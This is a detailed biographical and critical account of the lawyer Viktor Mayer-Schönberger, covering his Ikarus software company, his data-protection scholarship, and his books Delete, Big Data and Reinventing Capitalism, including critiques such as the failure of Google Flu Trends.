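# Viktor Mayer-Schönberger: career, co-authors and main books

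## Law degrees, the Ikarus software company and the first academic posts

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger (born 1966) is an Austrian lawyer and former software entrepreneur who has held the chair of Internet Governance and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute since 2010. Internet governance means the rules, institutions and technical decisions that shape the internet and how people use it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* lists information privacy, cyberlaw and regulation among his fields. Readers outside universities know him mostly for *Delete* (2009), in which he proposed expiration dates for digital information, and *Big Data* (2013), which he wrote with the journalist Kenneth Cukier. He holds a doctorate and the habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification that entitles scholars in Austria or Germany to teach a subject independently.

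He went to school in Zell am See, a town in the province of Salzburg where his mother owned the cinema, and then studied law at the University of Salzburg. He earned the Mag.iur., Austria's first-level law degree, in 1988 and an LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, from Harvard Law School in 1989. Salzburg awarded him a doctorate (Dr.iur.) in 1991 for a thesis on how Austria and the United States put the principle of equality into practice. In 1992 he earned an MSc (Econ) from the London School of Economics, which gave that title to master's degrees across the social sciences, so it does not show that he studied economics. He completed his habilitation at the University of Graz in 2001.

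He also did well in the International Physics Olympiad and an Austrian contest for young programmers. The profile *Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* by London Speaker Bureau, which books him for lectures, places both successes during his law studies. That is unlikely for the Olympiad, which admits only pupils who have not yet started university.

### Core Wars and the beginnings of Ikarus

The software company developed while he was earning these degrees, and its best-known product grew out of a hobby. In May 1984 the columnist A. K. Dewdney wrote in *Scientific American* about Core War, a game in which two programs fight each other inside the memory of a simulated computer. According to *Pioneering work since 1986*, IKARUS Security Software's own history, an article in the magazine that year prompted Mayer-Schönberger and Joachim Schneider to write, in their spare time, software with which players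 could write and compile fighting programs and hold competitions. The two became "European Coordinators" of the International Core Wars Society. This must have been after 1984, since players set up the society about a year after the first article, according to *Core War Frequently Asked Questions*.

Players of the game write programs in Redcode, a language of ten simple instructions, and the simulator lets each side execute one instruction per turn. A program that can no longer run loses. The simplest fighting program, as Dewdney explains in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, is the single instruction MOV 0 1, which copies itself into the next memory cell. The simulator then executes the copy, so this "Imp" moves through memory and leaves a trail of copies. If it crosses an opponent, the opponent sooner or later executes the Imp's instruction instead of its own. MICE, which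 beat 30 other entries at the first international tournament in Boston, had only eight instructions. Two of them copied the whole program to a place about 833 cells away, another set the copy running, and the original then began again.

Players also built defences. Dewdney's entry contained a two-instruction guard that kept writing a zero into the cell in front of it, the only direction from which an Imp could attack. Each copy of MICE checked whether its first cell still held a zero, and shut itself down if the cell had been overwritten.

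A computer virus likewise copies itself and gets other programs to execute its code. Someone who had built a Core Wars system had therefore already encountered replication, takeover and tamper detection on a small scale. Unlike a virus, a Redcode program could not leave the simulator and spread to other computers on diskettes.

Mayer-Schönberger founded IKARUS Software GmbH in Zell am See in 1986, when he was about twenty. The company wrote custom programs in BASIC and COBOL for small and medium-sized firms, which was unprofitable according to IKARUS Security Software. It also sold a design tool for COBOL programmers. Microsoft recommended the tool and negotiated with Ikarus about it for a while, but then closed its own COBOL team and bought a compiler that already had such a tool.

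The firm was counting on TIM, short for "Time Is Money", an appointment manager that stayed active in the background while the user did other work. It could display a packed week in less than a second, even from a floppy disk, and was written in more than 30,000 lines of assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. TIM sold well, but the sales partners in Europe and North America got into financial difficulties, and Ikarus lost almost seven figures in licence income. The size of the loss is unclear because the company's history doesn't give the currency, and a million Austrian schillings was then worth only roughly 80,000 US dollars.

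The common statement that Ikarus started as a data security company is therefore wrong. It appears in London Speaker Bureau's agency profile and in legalanthology.ch's *Viktor Mayer-Schönberger*, a short biography on a site for legal texts, and it confuses the company's later product with its original business. The company's own history is not neutral either, but it is far more detailed, and a firm has little reason to invent unprofitable contracts and failed partners. Its timeline places the founding next to a boast that Ikarus was one of the first makers of anti-virus software in the world, which may be why the two events were merged.

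### Virus Utilities

In autumn 1987 a TIM user sent Ikarus a diskette and wrote that something had broken. The staff analysed it and found a computer virus, the first they had seen "in the wild", meaning outside any experiment. *Katharina Feiertag*, IKARUS Security Software's profile of one of its developers, calls the program a worm. "Virus" fits better, since a worm normally spreads by itself across a network and this program arrived on a disk.

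Ikarus removed the virus quickly because the people there already understood the principle. Mayer-Schönberger then wrote a concept for a package he named Virus Utilities, which was meant to scan a user's floppy disks for viruses, remove any it found, and protect against viruses that nobody had yet identified.

The third task, protecting against viruses that no one has examined, is harder than the other two. A scanner can look for a byte sequence from a known virus, and a removal routine can undo changes that a programmer has already studied, but protection against an unknown virus has to rely on what viruses generally do. Programmers of the period had two main methods. They could store a checksum of each program file and raise an alarm when the file no longer matched, or keep a small monitor in memory that intervened when one program tried to write to another. The first method is similar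 to the test that MICE ran on its own first cell, and the second resembles TIM only in that both had to stay resident while other software ran. The company's history does not record which method the first Virus Utilities used, so these similarities show only that the problem was familiar, not that code or techniques passed from the game into the product.

The first beta version was ready in June 1988, and the release followed that autumn. The package later became IKARUS anti.virus. Short biographies usually say that Mayer-Schönberger "developed" it, but IKARUS Security Software credits him only with the concept and the name. The company's account fits the dates better, because an LL.M. awarded in 1989 normally means a year at Harvard that began in autumn 1988, so he was probably in Massachusetts when the product went on sale.

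Sources further from the company make larger claims about how well Virus Utilities sold. IKARUS Security Software calls it the company's first and best-selling product. The biography on legalanthology.ch calls it the best-selling Austrian software product. Convoco's *Prof. Dr Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* calls it the best-selling software product in Austria, a much bigger claim, because it would mean that a small Zell am See firm's product outsold every foreign program on the Austrian market, including Microsoft's. None of the three sources gives the number of copies sold, the year or who counted the sales. The first claim is easy to believe, but the other two need evidence, such as a sales ranking from the trade press of the time, before anyone repeats them as fact.

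Mayer-Schönberger is said to have been voted a "Top-5 Software Entrepreneur in Austria" in 1991, but the biographies that include the title don't mention a jury, magazine or association. The title may well be genuine, but for now those biographies are the only evidence for it.

At least one piece of evidence for the product comes from outside the company. The computing collection of TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, holds two original Ikarus virus protection disks from 1992, one in each of the two floppy formats then in use. The catalogue entry lists the maker as IKARUS Security Software GmbH, a name the firm adopted only in 2007, so the entry dates from long after the disks were made. The disks confirm that Ikarus was supplying anti-virus software in the early 1990s, but they don't show how many customers bought it.

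### The sale of the company

Mayer-Schönberger sold Ikarus in 1992, according to London Speaker Bureau. The company's own timeline lists no sale that year. It lists a move to Vienna in 1994 and a management buy-out in 1997, in which employees took over the company and the management acquired a majority of the capital. Josef Pichlmayr, who joined Ikarus in 1993 and became chief executive during the buy-out, dates it to 1998/99 in *Josef Pichlmayr*, an interview on the IKARUS Security Software website.

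The discrepancy between 1997 and 1998/99 is minor, since a buy-out can take more than a year from agreement to completion and Pichlmayr was answering from memory. It is less clear who owned the firm during the five years or more between the founder's reported sale and the buy-out. The company's history names no owner for these years. Perhaps the founder sold to an outside investor who later sold to the staff. He may also have given up the management in 1992 but kept some of the shares, in which case "sold" is shorthand for a more gradual exit.

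The 1992 date is uncertain, because the profile that gives it also names Kenneth Cukier as co-author of *Delete*, which Mayer-Schönberger wrote alone. Austria's company register records the shareholders of every GmbH, so an extract would settle both the date and the buyer. Without one, there is not enough evidence to state that he sold Ikarus to its employees.

### Into information law

According to London Speaker Bureau, he spent two years after the sale running his father's tax consultancy, then headed a project on information law at the Austrian Institute for European Legal Policy in Salzburg, and became an assistant professor at the University of Vienna's law faculty in 1996. He left for Harvard at the end of the decade.

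Information law governs who may collect, hold, use and pass on information, and it overlaps with older subjects such as copyright, telecommunications and data protection. Mayer-Schönberger's first books in German cover this field for practising lawyers. *Das Recht am Info-Highway* ("The law on the information highway") appeared in 1997. The entry *Mayer-Schönberger, Viktor 1966-* in KrimDok, a criminology catalogue at the University of Tübingen, also lists a volume on selected legal problems of the Telecommunications Act 1997, which opened Austria's telephone market to competition. *Information und Recht* followed in 2000 and, according to its subtitle, ranges from data protection to copyright. A book on the Austrian data protection act appeared in 2006.

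His most influential early work is "Generational Development of Data Protection in Europe", an English-language chapter in *Technology and Privacy: The New Landscape* (1997), which Philip Agre and Marc Rotenberg edited for MIT Press. He divides European data protection law into four generations, each addressing a weakness of the one before.

The first generation of data protection laws dates from the 1970s and includes the law of the German state of Hesse (1970), the Swedish Data Act (1973) and the German federal act of 1977. Governments and large companies were then planning central data banks on a few very large computers, so legislators regulated the machines. Operators had to register their data banks or obtain licences for them, and a special authority supervised the data banks, while individual citizens had little role.

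Smaller and cheaper computers made that approach impractical, since an authority that could license a few dozen data banks was unable to handle many thousands. The second generation, for which Mayer-Schönberger's main examples are France and Austria, therefore gave rights to the people whose data were involved, and Austria put data protection into its constitution. Citizens could now object or withhold consent. In practice, he points out, someone who refuses to give data to a bank, an insurer or a welfare office usually goes without the account, the policy or the benefit.

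The third generation tried to turn this right to refuse into continuous participation. Its central text, the German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment, established a right of "informational self-determination", which meant that people should be able to decide at every stage what happens to information about them. Exercising the right took time and money and brought social disadvantages, so it remained the privilege of a minority.

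The fourth generation of laws responded to that disappointment. Legislators strengthened individuals' position, for instance by making it easier to claim compensation. They also took some decisions away from individuals, mainly by prohibiting most processing of sensitive data, and added rules for particular sectors. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive belongs to this generation.

The scheme works better as an ordering of ideas than as a chronology, since German law appears in both the first and third generations, and a statute of the 1990s can still contain a registration duty from the 1970s. It is valuable for the mechanism it proposes, in which legislators adopt a new legal technique when a change in computing defeats the old one, and for its scepticism about consent. A lawyer who believes that people rarely use their rights will look for protection that works without their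 constant attention, and the expiration date in *Delete* is an attempt at that. Later scholars took up the chapter mainly as history. For example, *Privacy The New Generations* (2010), an article in *International Data Privacy Law*, refers readers to it for the technological background to the European rules then in force.

His habilitation, which he obtained at the law faculty in Graz in 2001 while already teaching at Harvard, confirmed this specialism. The University of Graz gives its subjects as information law, legal informatics (the use of computing in law) and legal theory. Mayer-Schönberger's *Informationsrecht als Gestaltungsaufgabe* (2002), roughly "Information law as a task of design", reflects his position between Austrian and American legal culture. The essay is subtitled "a transatlantic encounter" and opens with the nearly 100 million Americans who were online at the start of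 the millennium, many of whom felt they had entered a new space.

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook had mocked the idea that that space needed a law of its own. He compared it to a "law of the horse", which would be unnecessary because ordinary contract and tort law already covers the sale and racing of horses and the injuries they cause. Mayer-Schönberger takes up three arguments on this question. The Harvard and Stanford lawyer Lawrence Lessig argues that the structure of the network, especially its software, regulates behaviour much as statutes do. Another argument draws on the economist Ronald Coase and transaction costs. The last concerns the substance of the rules, which Mayer-Schönberger treats as a "tragic choice", legal scholars' term for a decision in which a society can honour one of its basic values only at the expense of another. He spends about seven pages on the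 American debate and about four on European information law, then turns to the obstacle between them.

On 22 September 2020, the University of Graz made Mayer-Schönberger an honorary professor of information law and legal theory. In Austria, the title carries a duty to teach regularly without pay.

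## Harvard, Singapore and the book Delete

Mayer-Schönberger taught for about ten years at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and then moved to the National University of Singapore. His biographies agree on that order but differ on the years. The Carnegie Council says he joined Harvard in 1998. European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger*, a CV, lists him as associate professor there from 1999 to 2008, and KrimDok gives 1999 to 2007. He has written that he moved from Austria to the United States at the end of 1998, so he probably moved that year and started the post in 1999. He is unlikely to have left before late 2007, because Belfer Center's *Information Technology and Governance* (2007), which announces a conference on 14 November, still places him at the Kennedy School.

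In Singapore he was associate professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy and directed its Information and Innovation Policy Research Centre. The Alpbach CV dates both posts from 2008 to 2010, while the Carnegie Council credits him with "three years" there, which must be a count of calendar years. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Viktor Mayer-Schönberger Appointed Professor of Internet Governance and Regulation* (2010), he took up the Oxford chair on 1 October 2010, so even a start on 1 January 2008 would leave only two years and nine months. From 2009 to 2011 he also advised the Austrian finance minister, Josef Pröll, on economic policy.

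Much of his work at Harvard concerned electronic government, which usually meant putting public services online. *Governance and Information Technology* (MIT Press, 2007) is a collection of essays he edited with David Lazer, a colleague at the Kennedy School. The Belfer Center names both men as editors, though short biographies often list only Mayer-Schönberger. They wanted researchers to look beyond websites and transactions to "information government", meaning the flows of information inside the state, between the state and citizens, and among citizens. A ministry can put all its forms online without changing what it knows, shares or hides. The Oxford Internet Institute also lists Google's market power in search and the regulation of virtual worlds, online environments where users meet and trade, among his subjects from these years.

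He also chaired the Rueschlikon Conference on Information Policy. Kenneth Cukier, later his co-author, wrote the conference's 2006 report on entrepreneurship. According to Blogs.Harvard's *How can Public Policy Encourage Innovation and Entrepreneurship?* (2006), the report advised governments to invest in education and soften the consequences of failure.

Cukier also had a part in the origin of *Delete*. In February 2007 Mayer-Schönberger wrote half a page of notes titled "the right to be forgotten". When Cukier rang to ask for new ideas on privacy and ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday surroundings), Mayer-Schönberger suggested forgetting, and Cukier put it into a report. *Useful Void*, a Harvard working paper by Mayer-Schönberger, followed that April. It already rejected comprehensive new laws and called for one simple rule that would make forgetting the default again.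 To his surprise, newspapers covered the paper, and Princeton University Press published *Delete* in 2009.

### Why people forgot, and why computers do not

In *Delete*, Mayer-Schönberger (2009) explains that people have always forgotten most things because remembering has required effort and resources. The brain discards most of what the senses deliver before it reaches long-term memory, and much of the rest becomes hard to retrieve. Language, writing and print let people pass memories on, but each record still took labour and material, so someone had to decide that it was worth keeping.

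He names four technical changes that reversed this. Digitization made perfect copies possible, whereas copying a tape or a photocopy lost some quality each time. Storage became almost free. In 2006 dollars, a megabyte of disk space cost about $70,000 in the 1950s, under $500 in 1980, one cent in 2000 and a hundredth of a cent in 2008. Search made old material easy to find, and global networks made it available from anywhere. People now keep everything because storage costs so little and deciding what to delete takes thought.

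*Delete* begins its account of the harm to power with two cases from 2006. Stacy Snyder, a 25-year-old trainee teacher, had posted a photo on MySpace of herself wearing a pirate's hat and drinking from a plastic cup, captioned "drunken pirate". Her university refused her the teaching certificate, and she sued and lost. Andrew Feldmar, a psychotherapist from Vancouver, was driving to Seattle airport to collect a friend when a US border guard looked him up online and found a 2001 journal article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. The guards held him for four hours and barred him from the country.

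Mayer-Schönberger concludes from such cases that people will censor themselves. He compares this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates behave because they can never tell whether a guard is watching. Snyder had to consider anyone who might read her words at the time, while Feldmar had to consider readers decades later, which is harder because nobody knows what a future employer or official will object to. Information also accumulates in the hands of those who collect it. Until 2007 Google kept every search query and could link many of them to individuals who had long forgotten them.

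The harm to judgement over time can occur even if no one else sees the data. In his example, Jane is pleased that her old friend John wants to meet for coffee. She searches her mailbox for the name of a café, comes across an angry exchange from years ago, and can no longer think of him as she did an hour earlier. If the two made up in person, the mailbox has no record of it. Mayer-Schönberger argues that people are bad at discounting old information by its age because forgetting has always done it for them. The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar tested himself on a diary he had kept for six years and found that a date almost never helped him recall the event.

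This part of the argument is the more original, but its evidence is weaker. Jane is invented, and Wagenaar tested only one person. The book's other example is "AJ", a Californian who remembers nearly every day since she was eleven and calls it a burden. Her case differs from that of someone with a full mailbox, because she cannot stop remembering, while the mailbox's owner sees old messages only after opening it.

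### The answers he finds insufficient

Mayer-Schönberger discusses three existing answers that deal with power. People could share less, which he calls digital abstinence, but they would give up real benefits now to avoid uncertain trouble later. They could rely on privacy rights. In the early 1990s he asked all of Germany's data protection commissioners for cases in which someone had won damages using those rights, and they knew of none. Rights also last only as long as the state that honours them. The Dutch population register of the 1930s recorded religion, and after the invasion the Nazis used it to find their victims. They murdered 73 percent of Dutch Jews, against 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Finally, software could control each use of personal data, as it restricts the copying of films, but it would have to monitor what everyone does with the data, which would itself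 be surveillance.

Other proposals address time. The researcher danah boyd expects young people to develop ways of coping with old information, but Mayer-Schönberger doubts that human memory can change within a couple of generations. Laws could limit what organisations collect and how long they keep it, an approach called "information ecology" that he and Lazer had advocated earlier. He still likes these laws, but they are blunt, and after the attacks of September 2001 governments were requiring companies to keep more data. A third proposal is for people to record everything, so that no fact lacks its context. Nobody would have time to review such a record, and it would still omit what people were thinking.

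### How an expiration date works

His own proposal is that every stored file should carry a date, chosen by the user, on which the computer deletes it. Suppose Anna writes a letter to her landlord about a dispute on 1 March 2010. To save it, she must enter a name, a folder and an expiration date, which she sets to one year by choosing from a list. The date becomes part of the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, such as the time a photo was taken. A small program checks the disk every day and erases the letter on 1 March 2011. Until then, Anna can move the date later if the dispute continues or earlier if it ends soon.

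If Anna e-mails the letter to her brother, the deletion date goes with it, and his computer will delete the copy on the same day. Whether he may change the date depends on how strict the law is. Under the mildest version he may, though it would be bad manners. Under a stricter one he needs Anna's consent. A legislature could also require digital signatures that make tampering difficult, though Mayer-Schönberger would reserve these for especially sensitive data. If her brother retypes the letter or photographs the screen, the new file won't have Anna's date and won't be deleted with the original.

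In *Delete*, Mayer-Schönberger argues that information about several people needs a joint expiration date. He imagines a camera that sends a signal before it takes a picture. Small devices on people's key rings reply with how long their owners want the photo kept, and the camera stores it with the shortest period it receives.

The law would have to make manufacturers build all this in, but the main purpose is to make people think briefly about how long information stays useful. This is also a weakness, because a user in a hurry will choose the longest period on the list every time, much as people click through cookie warnings, and the default will not have changed.

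### Objections and replies

Mayer-Schönberger concedes that copies will leak, but argues that a rule can work without perfect enforcement if most people accept it. That is a fair answer for company databases, which would hold less on everyone if most old records disappeared. It does not help someone with an embarrassing photo online, because people can still find the photo if one copy remains in a search index.

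In a review of *Delete*, Parsons accepts the diagnosis but calls the plan to legislate forgetting into all data formats and operating systems "devastatingly incorrect". Such a law would be hard to enforce, because anyone can modify open-source software to leave out the clean-up program, and a national law does not reach software written abroad. Large companies could also refuse customers who choose short expiry dates. Mayer-Schönberger would let legislators set maximum retention periods, and he also points to competition between companies. After Google announced in 2007 that it would anonymise search queries within 24 months, Microsoft offered 18 and Yahoo 13, and Google came down to nine in 2008. But the companies chose those periods, not the users, and Mayer-Schönberger himself notes that Google planned to remove only the identifiers and keep the queries.

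Mayer-Schönberger also addresses the concern that historians might lose their sources. He answers that a society can exempt archives and libraries or require long expiration dates for records of important events. This assumes that somebody knows in advance what will matter, but historians often depend on letters and accounts that nobody at the time thought important. He discusses private losses through his own experience. He brought almost a decade of e-mail to Harvard in three backup copies, and none of them would open. He was devastated for about two days, then found that he never needed the messages.

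Mayer-Schönberger writes less about free expression in the book. Anna silences nobody by deleting her own letter, but an expiration date that also binds her brother may stop him from quoting it. Mayer-Schönberger leaves each society to settle such conflicts, and mentions European courts that had to decide whether the public could learn the names of former Communist informants.

The hardest case comes from his afterword to the 2011 paperback. A woman who had served a prison sentence and built a new life rang a radio programme on which he was a guest. A classmate of her child had found her mug shot on a website, and her neighbours now avoided her. She asked what she could do, and he told Big Think that he had answered "Nothing". An expiration date would not have helped her, since the website's owner would have set it. Expiration dates don't fit the book's opening cases well either. Snyder's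 photo was recent, and Feldmar had published his article in a journal, where few authors would choose a date five years off.

Reviewers mostly praised the book for raising the problem. The most useful observation came from Herbert Burkert, who says in his review for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, that he is a long-time friend of Mayer-Schönberger. He pointed out that laws depend on unspoken assumptions about what is practically possible, and that when technology removes a limit, lawmakers must decide whether they had valued it or merely put up with it.

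*Delete* won the Media Ecology Association's Marshall McLuhan Award for Outstanding Book and the Don K. Price Award in 2010, according to Princeton University Press. The Don K. Price Award came from the American Political Science Association's section on science, technology and environmental politics, though the Alpbach CV describes it as the association's prize for the best science book of the year.

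### Google Spain and the right to be forgotten

On 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave people in the radio caller's position a remedy. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had objected that a Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper notice about a property auction over his social security debts. As Floridi explains in *The Right to Be Forgotten*, the court held that a search engine is responsible for the personal information it processes from other people's pages. It must therefore consider requests to remove links from the results for a person's name, for instance when they are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant". Poynter (2014) reported that the page itself may still be lawful and stay online.

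Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers anyone who holds personal data, not only search engines. During negotiations over the draft, Tamò and George (2014) noted that legislators had renamed the right to be forgotten a "right of erasure" and changed little else. The article's final heading uses both names.

| | Expiration date | Google Spain | Article 17 |
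|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user who saves the information | The person whose name someone searches | The person whom the data concern |
| When | On saving the file | After finding the link | When a legal ground applies, such as withdrawn consent |
| What disappears | The file, and copies that keep the date | The link in results for that name | The data, with exceptions for free expression, archives and others |

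Both legal remedies depend on a person noticing a problem and making a request, and Mayer-Schönberger had predicted in *Delete* that few people would bother. But Google's request form drew more than 40,000 applications within days, according to de Hert and Papakonstantinou in *How the European Google Decision May Have Nothing To Do With…*. Filling in a free form is much easier than suing for damages, so difficulty may have kept people from using their rights more than indifference did. Neither remedy helps Jane, whose problem is in her own mailbox.

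The ruling also revived the dispute about free expression. In *Data Privacy and Dignitary Privacy*, Post (2018) objects that the court applied data-handling rules to links to true information, and thinks it analysed both privacy and free expression badly. CITP's *Google Spain and the “Right to Be Forgotten”*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, warns of damage to the digital historical record.

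The concept of a "right to be forgotten" is older than *Delete*. French lawyers were discussing a *droit à l'oubli*, a right to oblivion, in the 1960s. France's data protection act of 1978 let people demand the erasure of outdated data, and in 1983 a Paris court recognised a right to oblivion for people once caught up in public events. The Garamond Agency, which represents authors, is therefore wrong to credit *Delete* with coining the concept. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Google Can Now Delete Your Past* (2014) shares an article that calls Mayer-Schönberger its "godfather". Tamò and George's narrower claim, that *Delete* was the first comprehensive treatment of such a right online, is easier to defend.

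The book's proposal did not become European policy either. German ministers took up expiration dates in 2010, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy authority, advocated them in January 2011, but the regulation does not provide for expiration dates set by users. Its closest equivalent is a requirement that organisations tell people how long they will store data, or how they will decide. The court relied on the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which Mayer-Schönberger quotes in *Delete* as an existing rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. On the day of the judgment, he argued in the *Guardian* that omitting search results does not amount to a right to be forgotten.

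## The Oxford chair and the books on data with Kenneth Cukier and Thomas Ramge

Mayer-Schönberger was a visiting research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute in November 2009. The institute announced his appointment to a chair on 12 May 2010, and he took it up on 1 October 2010, when he also became a fellow of Keble College. The chair is one of the institute's three statutory professorships, which are posts established under the university's own rules. He teaches a course called "Law and the Internet" on the limits of conventional legal institutions online, especially state-run ones. According to the University of Oxford, he was also the institute's Director of Advancement from February 2012 to February 2013, a title that at universities usually refers to fundraising and alumni relations.

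*Delete* was about the harm that comes from keeping information. At Oxford, Mayer-Schönberger turned to the value of using it and wrote four books on the subject with two journalists. Kenneth Cukier (born 1968), an American at *The Economist*, co-wrote *Big Data* (2013) and *Learning with Big Data* (2014). Thomas Ramge, a German author with a doctorate in the sociology of technology, co-wrote *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018) and *Access Rules* (2022).

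### The three shifts in Big Data

*Big Data* has sold over a million copies, according to Mayer-Schönberger's literary agency, Garamond. In the book, he and Cukier argue that cheap data collection and storage change in three ways how people learn about the world.

People can now often use all the data on a subject instead of a sample. Statisticians took samples because counting everything cost too much. A good sample works for the purpose it was designed for, but fails when someone later wants to study a small subgroup. The economists Steven Levitt and Mark Duggan found signs of match-fixing in sumo by examining about 32,000 bouts. The suspicious bouts were those in which one wrestler needed a last win to keep his rank and his opponent didn't. A random sample would have contained too few of them.

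Researchers can also accept messier data if they get far more of it. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft tested four methods for choosing the right word in a sentence. The method that did worst with half a million words of training text chose correctly about 75 percent of the time, but with a billion words it passed 95 percent and beat the other three.

Finally, a correlation is often enough to act on, even if nobody knows the cause. Carolyn McGregor, a computer scientist in Ontario, monitored premature babies and found that unusually stable vital signs tended to precede a serious infection, so doctors can use them as a warning.

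Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier use the term datafication for turning an aspect of the world into data that people can count and analyse. It differs from digitization. Google's scans of library books were at first digital pictures of pages, which readers could view but not search. The books became data only when software recognised the words, which let researchers count how often a phrase occurred in each decade.

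### Google Flu Trends

*Big Data* opens with an example that combines all three shifts. Google's engineers took the 50 million most common search terms in the United States and compared their frequency with past flu figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They tested 450 million models and chose one with 45 search terms. The CDC's figures were a week or two old when they came out, whereas Google could see searches immediately. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier wrote that Google's system was more useful and timely than the official statistics during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic.

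David Lazer, with whom Mayer-Schönberger had edited a book at Harvard, contradicted this in *Science* a year later. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the original system missed the 2009 pandemic completely. The engineers had fitted 50 million terms to only 1,152 data points, so many terms were bound to match by chance. They had already had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter, when flu usually spreads. The result was "part flu detector, part winter detector", and the 2009 pandemic was not confined to winter.

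Google revised the model in 2009, but it then overestimated instead. Between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2012–13 season they reached more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits with flu-like illness. Lazer and colleagues compared the model with a simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports. The mean error was 0.486 for Google's model, 0.311 for the projection and 0.232 for a model that used both.

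They suspect that Google caused much of the problem. It began suggesting further searches to users in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" in 2012. Both changes probably led more people to search for flu terms, even if no more people were ill.

Adding search data to the CDC's figures reduced the error by a quarter, so the searches did contain useful information. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, the same team wrote that such failures are not inherent to big data. But each of the three shifts needs a qualification. Having all the searches did not help, because flu records were scarce. Messy data do little harm when the errors cancel out, but Google's errors were nearly all in the same direction. And a correlation is safe to use only as long as the process behind it stays the same, which is hard to judge without some idea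 of why people search. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier never claimed that causes no longer matter, and they also recommend correlations as hints about where to look for causes. The failure of Google Flu Trends weakens that more modest claim much less than it weakens the idea that knowing "what" can replace knowing "why".

### Safeguards

*Big Data* also proposes ways to limit the harm. Companies find most uses for data after collecting them, so they can't ask for meaningful consent at the start. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier would therefore require a company to assess the risks of each new use, answer for the damage, and delete personal data after a set period. The deletion rule builds on the expiration date in *Delete*, but the user no longer chooses the date. The approach also fits Mayer-Schönberger's scepticism in the 1990s about consent, though it lets a company judge the risks of its own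 plans.

Their next safeguard is that a court or an employer should not punish people for what an algorithm predicts they will do, because that would deny that they could choose otherwise. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also want competition rules against "data barons" and a new profession of "algorithmists", who would audit such systems much as accountants audit a company's books.

*Learning with Big Data* applies these ideas to education, where records of how pupils work can show teachers which explanations fail. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier warn that the same records may follow pupils for years and limit what schools later let them try.

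### Markets with more data and less reliance on price

*Reinventing Capitalism* is about markets. *A Big Choice for Big Tech*, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge's 2018 summary of its policy argument for *Foreign Affairs*, explains that conventional markets condense most information into the price because telling everyone everything would cost too much, and that much detail is lost as a result. If a customer looks at a price and leaves, the seller doesn't know whether the product was too expensive or simply the wrong one.

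In a data-rich market, buyers can filter offers by many features, and software can recommend a match based on their past choices. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge point out that Amazon rarely has the lowest price, yet people shop there because they quickly find what suits them. About a third of its retail sales reportedly follow from its recommendations. Price would still matter in such a market, but buyers would rely on it less as a summary of an offer's other features. Better matching also can't replace price as a way to allocate scarce goods. If ten people want the same flat, the software can identify all ten, but only one of them can have it.

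Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge also see a danger in the recommendations. If nearly everyone relies on one company's software, a hidden error in it misleads all buyers at once, whereas one person's mistake in an ordinary market has little effect. They compare this to central planning.

In *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, Mayer-Schönberger describes three advantages of size. Large firms produce each unit more cheaply (scale effects), and some services become more useful as more people join them (network effects). Start-ups could once overcome both with better ideas. The third advantage, which he calls the feedback effect, is that software that learns from data improves with use, so the largest firm now also tends to innovate fastest. He thinks breaking up Google would not remove this effect, because one of the successors would probably pull ahead again.

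### How the data-sharing mandate works

His remedy is a progressive data-sharing mandate, which extends earlier work on search engines by the economist Jens Prüfer and colleagues. Any company above a threshold, for instance 10 percent of its market, would be legally required to share part of its data with other firms in that market, and the part would grow with its market share. The company would first remove personal identifiers. The records would then be chosen at random, so that it could not hand over only the useless ones. Rivals would fetch the data through an API, an interface that lets one computer system request data from another. The regulator would measure market shares and enforce access, but would not handle the data.

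In the MIT Technology Review interview *Making big tech companies share data could do more good*, Mayer-Schönberger suggested that big companies share up to 3 to 5 percent of their data, and called the numbers "back-of-the-envelope calculations". Suppose company A has 40 percent of a market and 400 million customer records, company B has 30 percent and 300 million, and ten small firms have 3 percent and 30 million each. Under a hypothetical data-sharing law, A must share 5 percent of its records and B 4 percent.

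| | Own records | Records received | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 400 million | 12 million from B | 3% |
| Company B | 300 million | 20 million from A | 7% |
| Each small firm | 30 million | 32 million from A and B | 107% |

Each small firm more than doubles its data, while A gains almost nothing. Since the selection is random, the small firms can also receive different records, which makes their software less likely to share the same faults.

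A small firm would still have less than a sixth of A's data. Mayer-Schönberger answers that each additional record improves the software less than the one before, so the small firm benefits most. This is plausible, but it weakens his diagnosis, because it means A's lead in data is a smaller advantage than the size of that lead suggests. The mandate is most useful in markets where 30 million records are too few to compete and 62 million are enough, and nobody knows how common such markets are.

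### Privacy and investment

The most obvious objection is that shared records might identify people. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge reply that firms would strip out "obvious personal identifiers" and that this would spread power "without compromising privacy". *Big Data* gives good reason to doubt this. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and within days reporters had used them to identify one user, a widow in Georgia. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier concluded that anonymisation works poorly when there is enough data.

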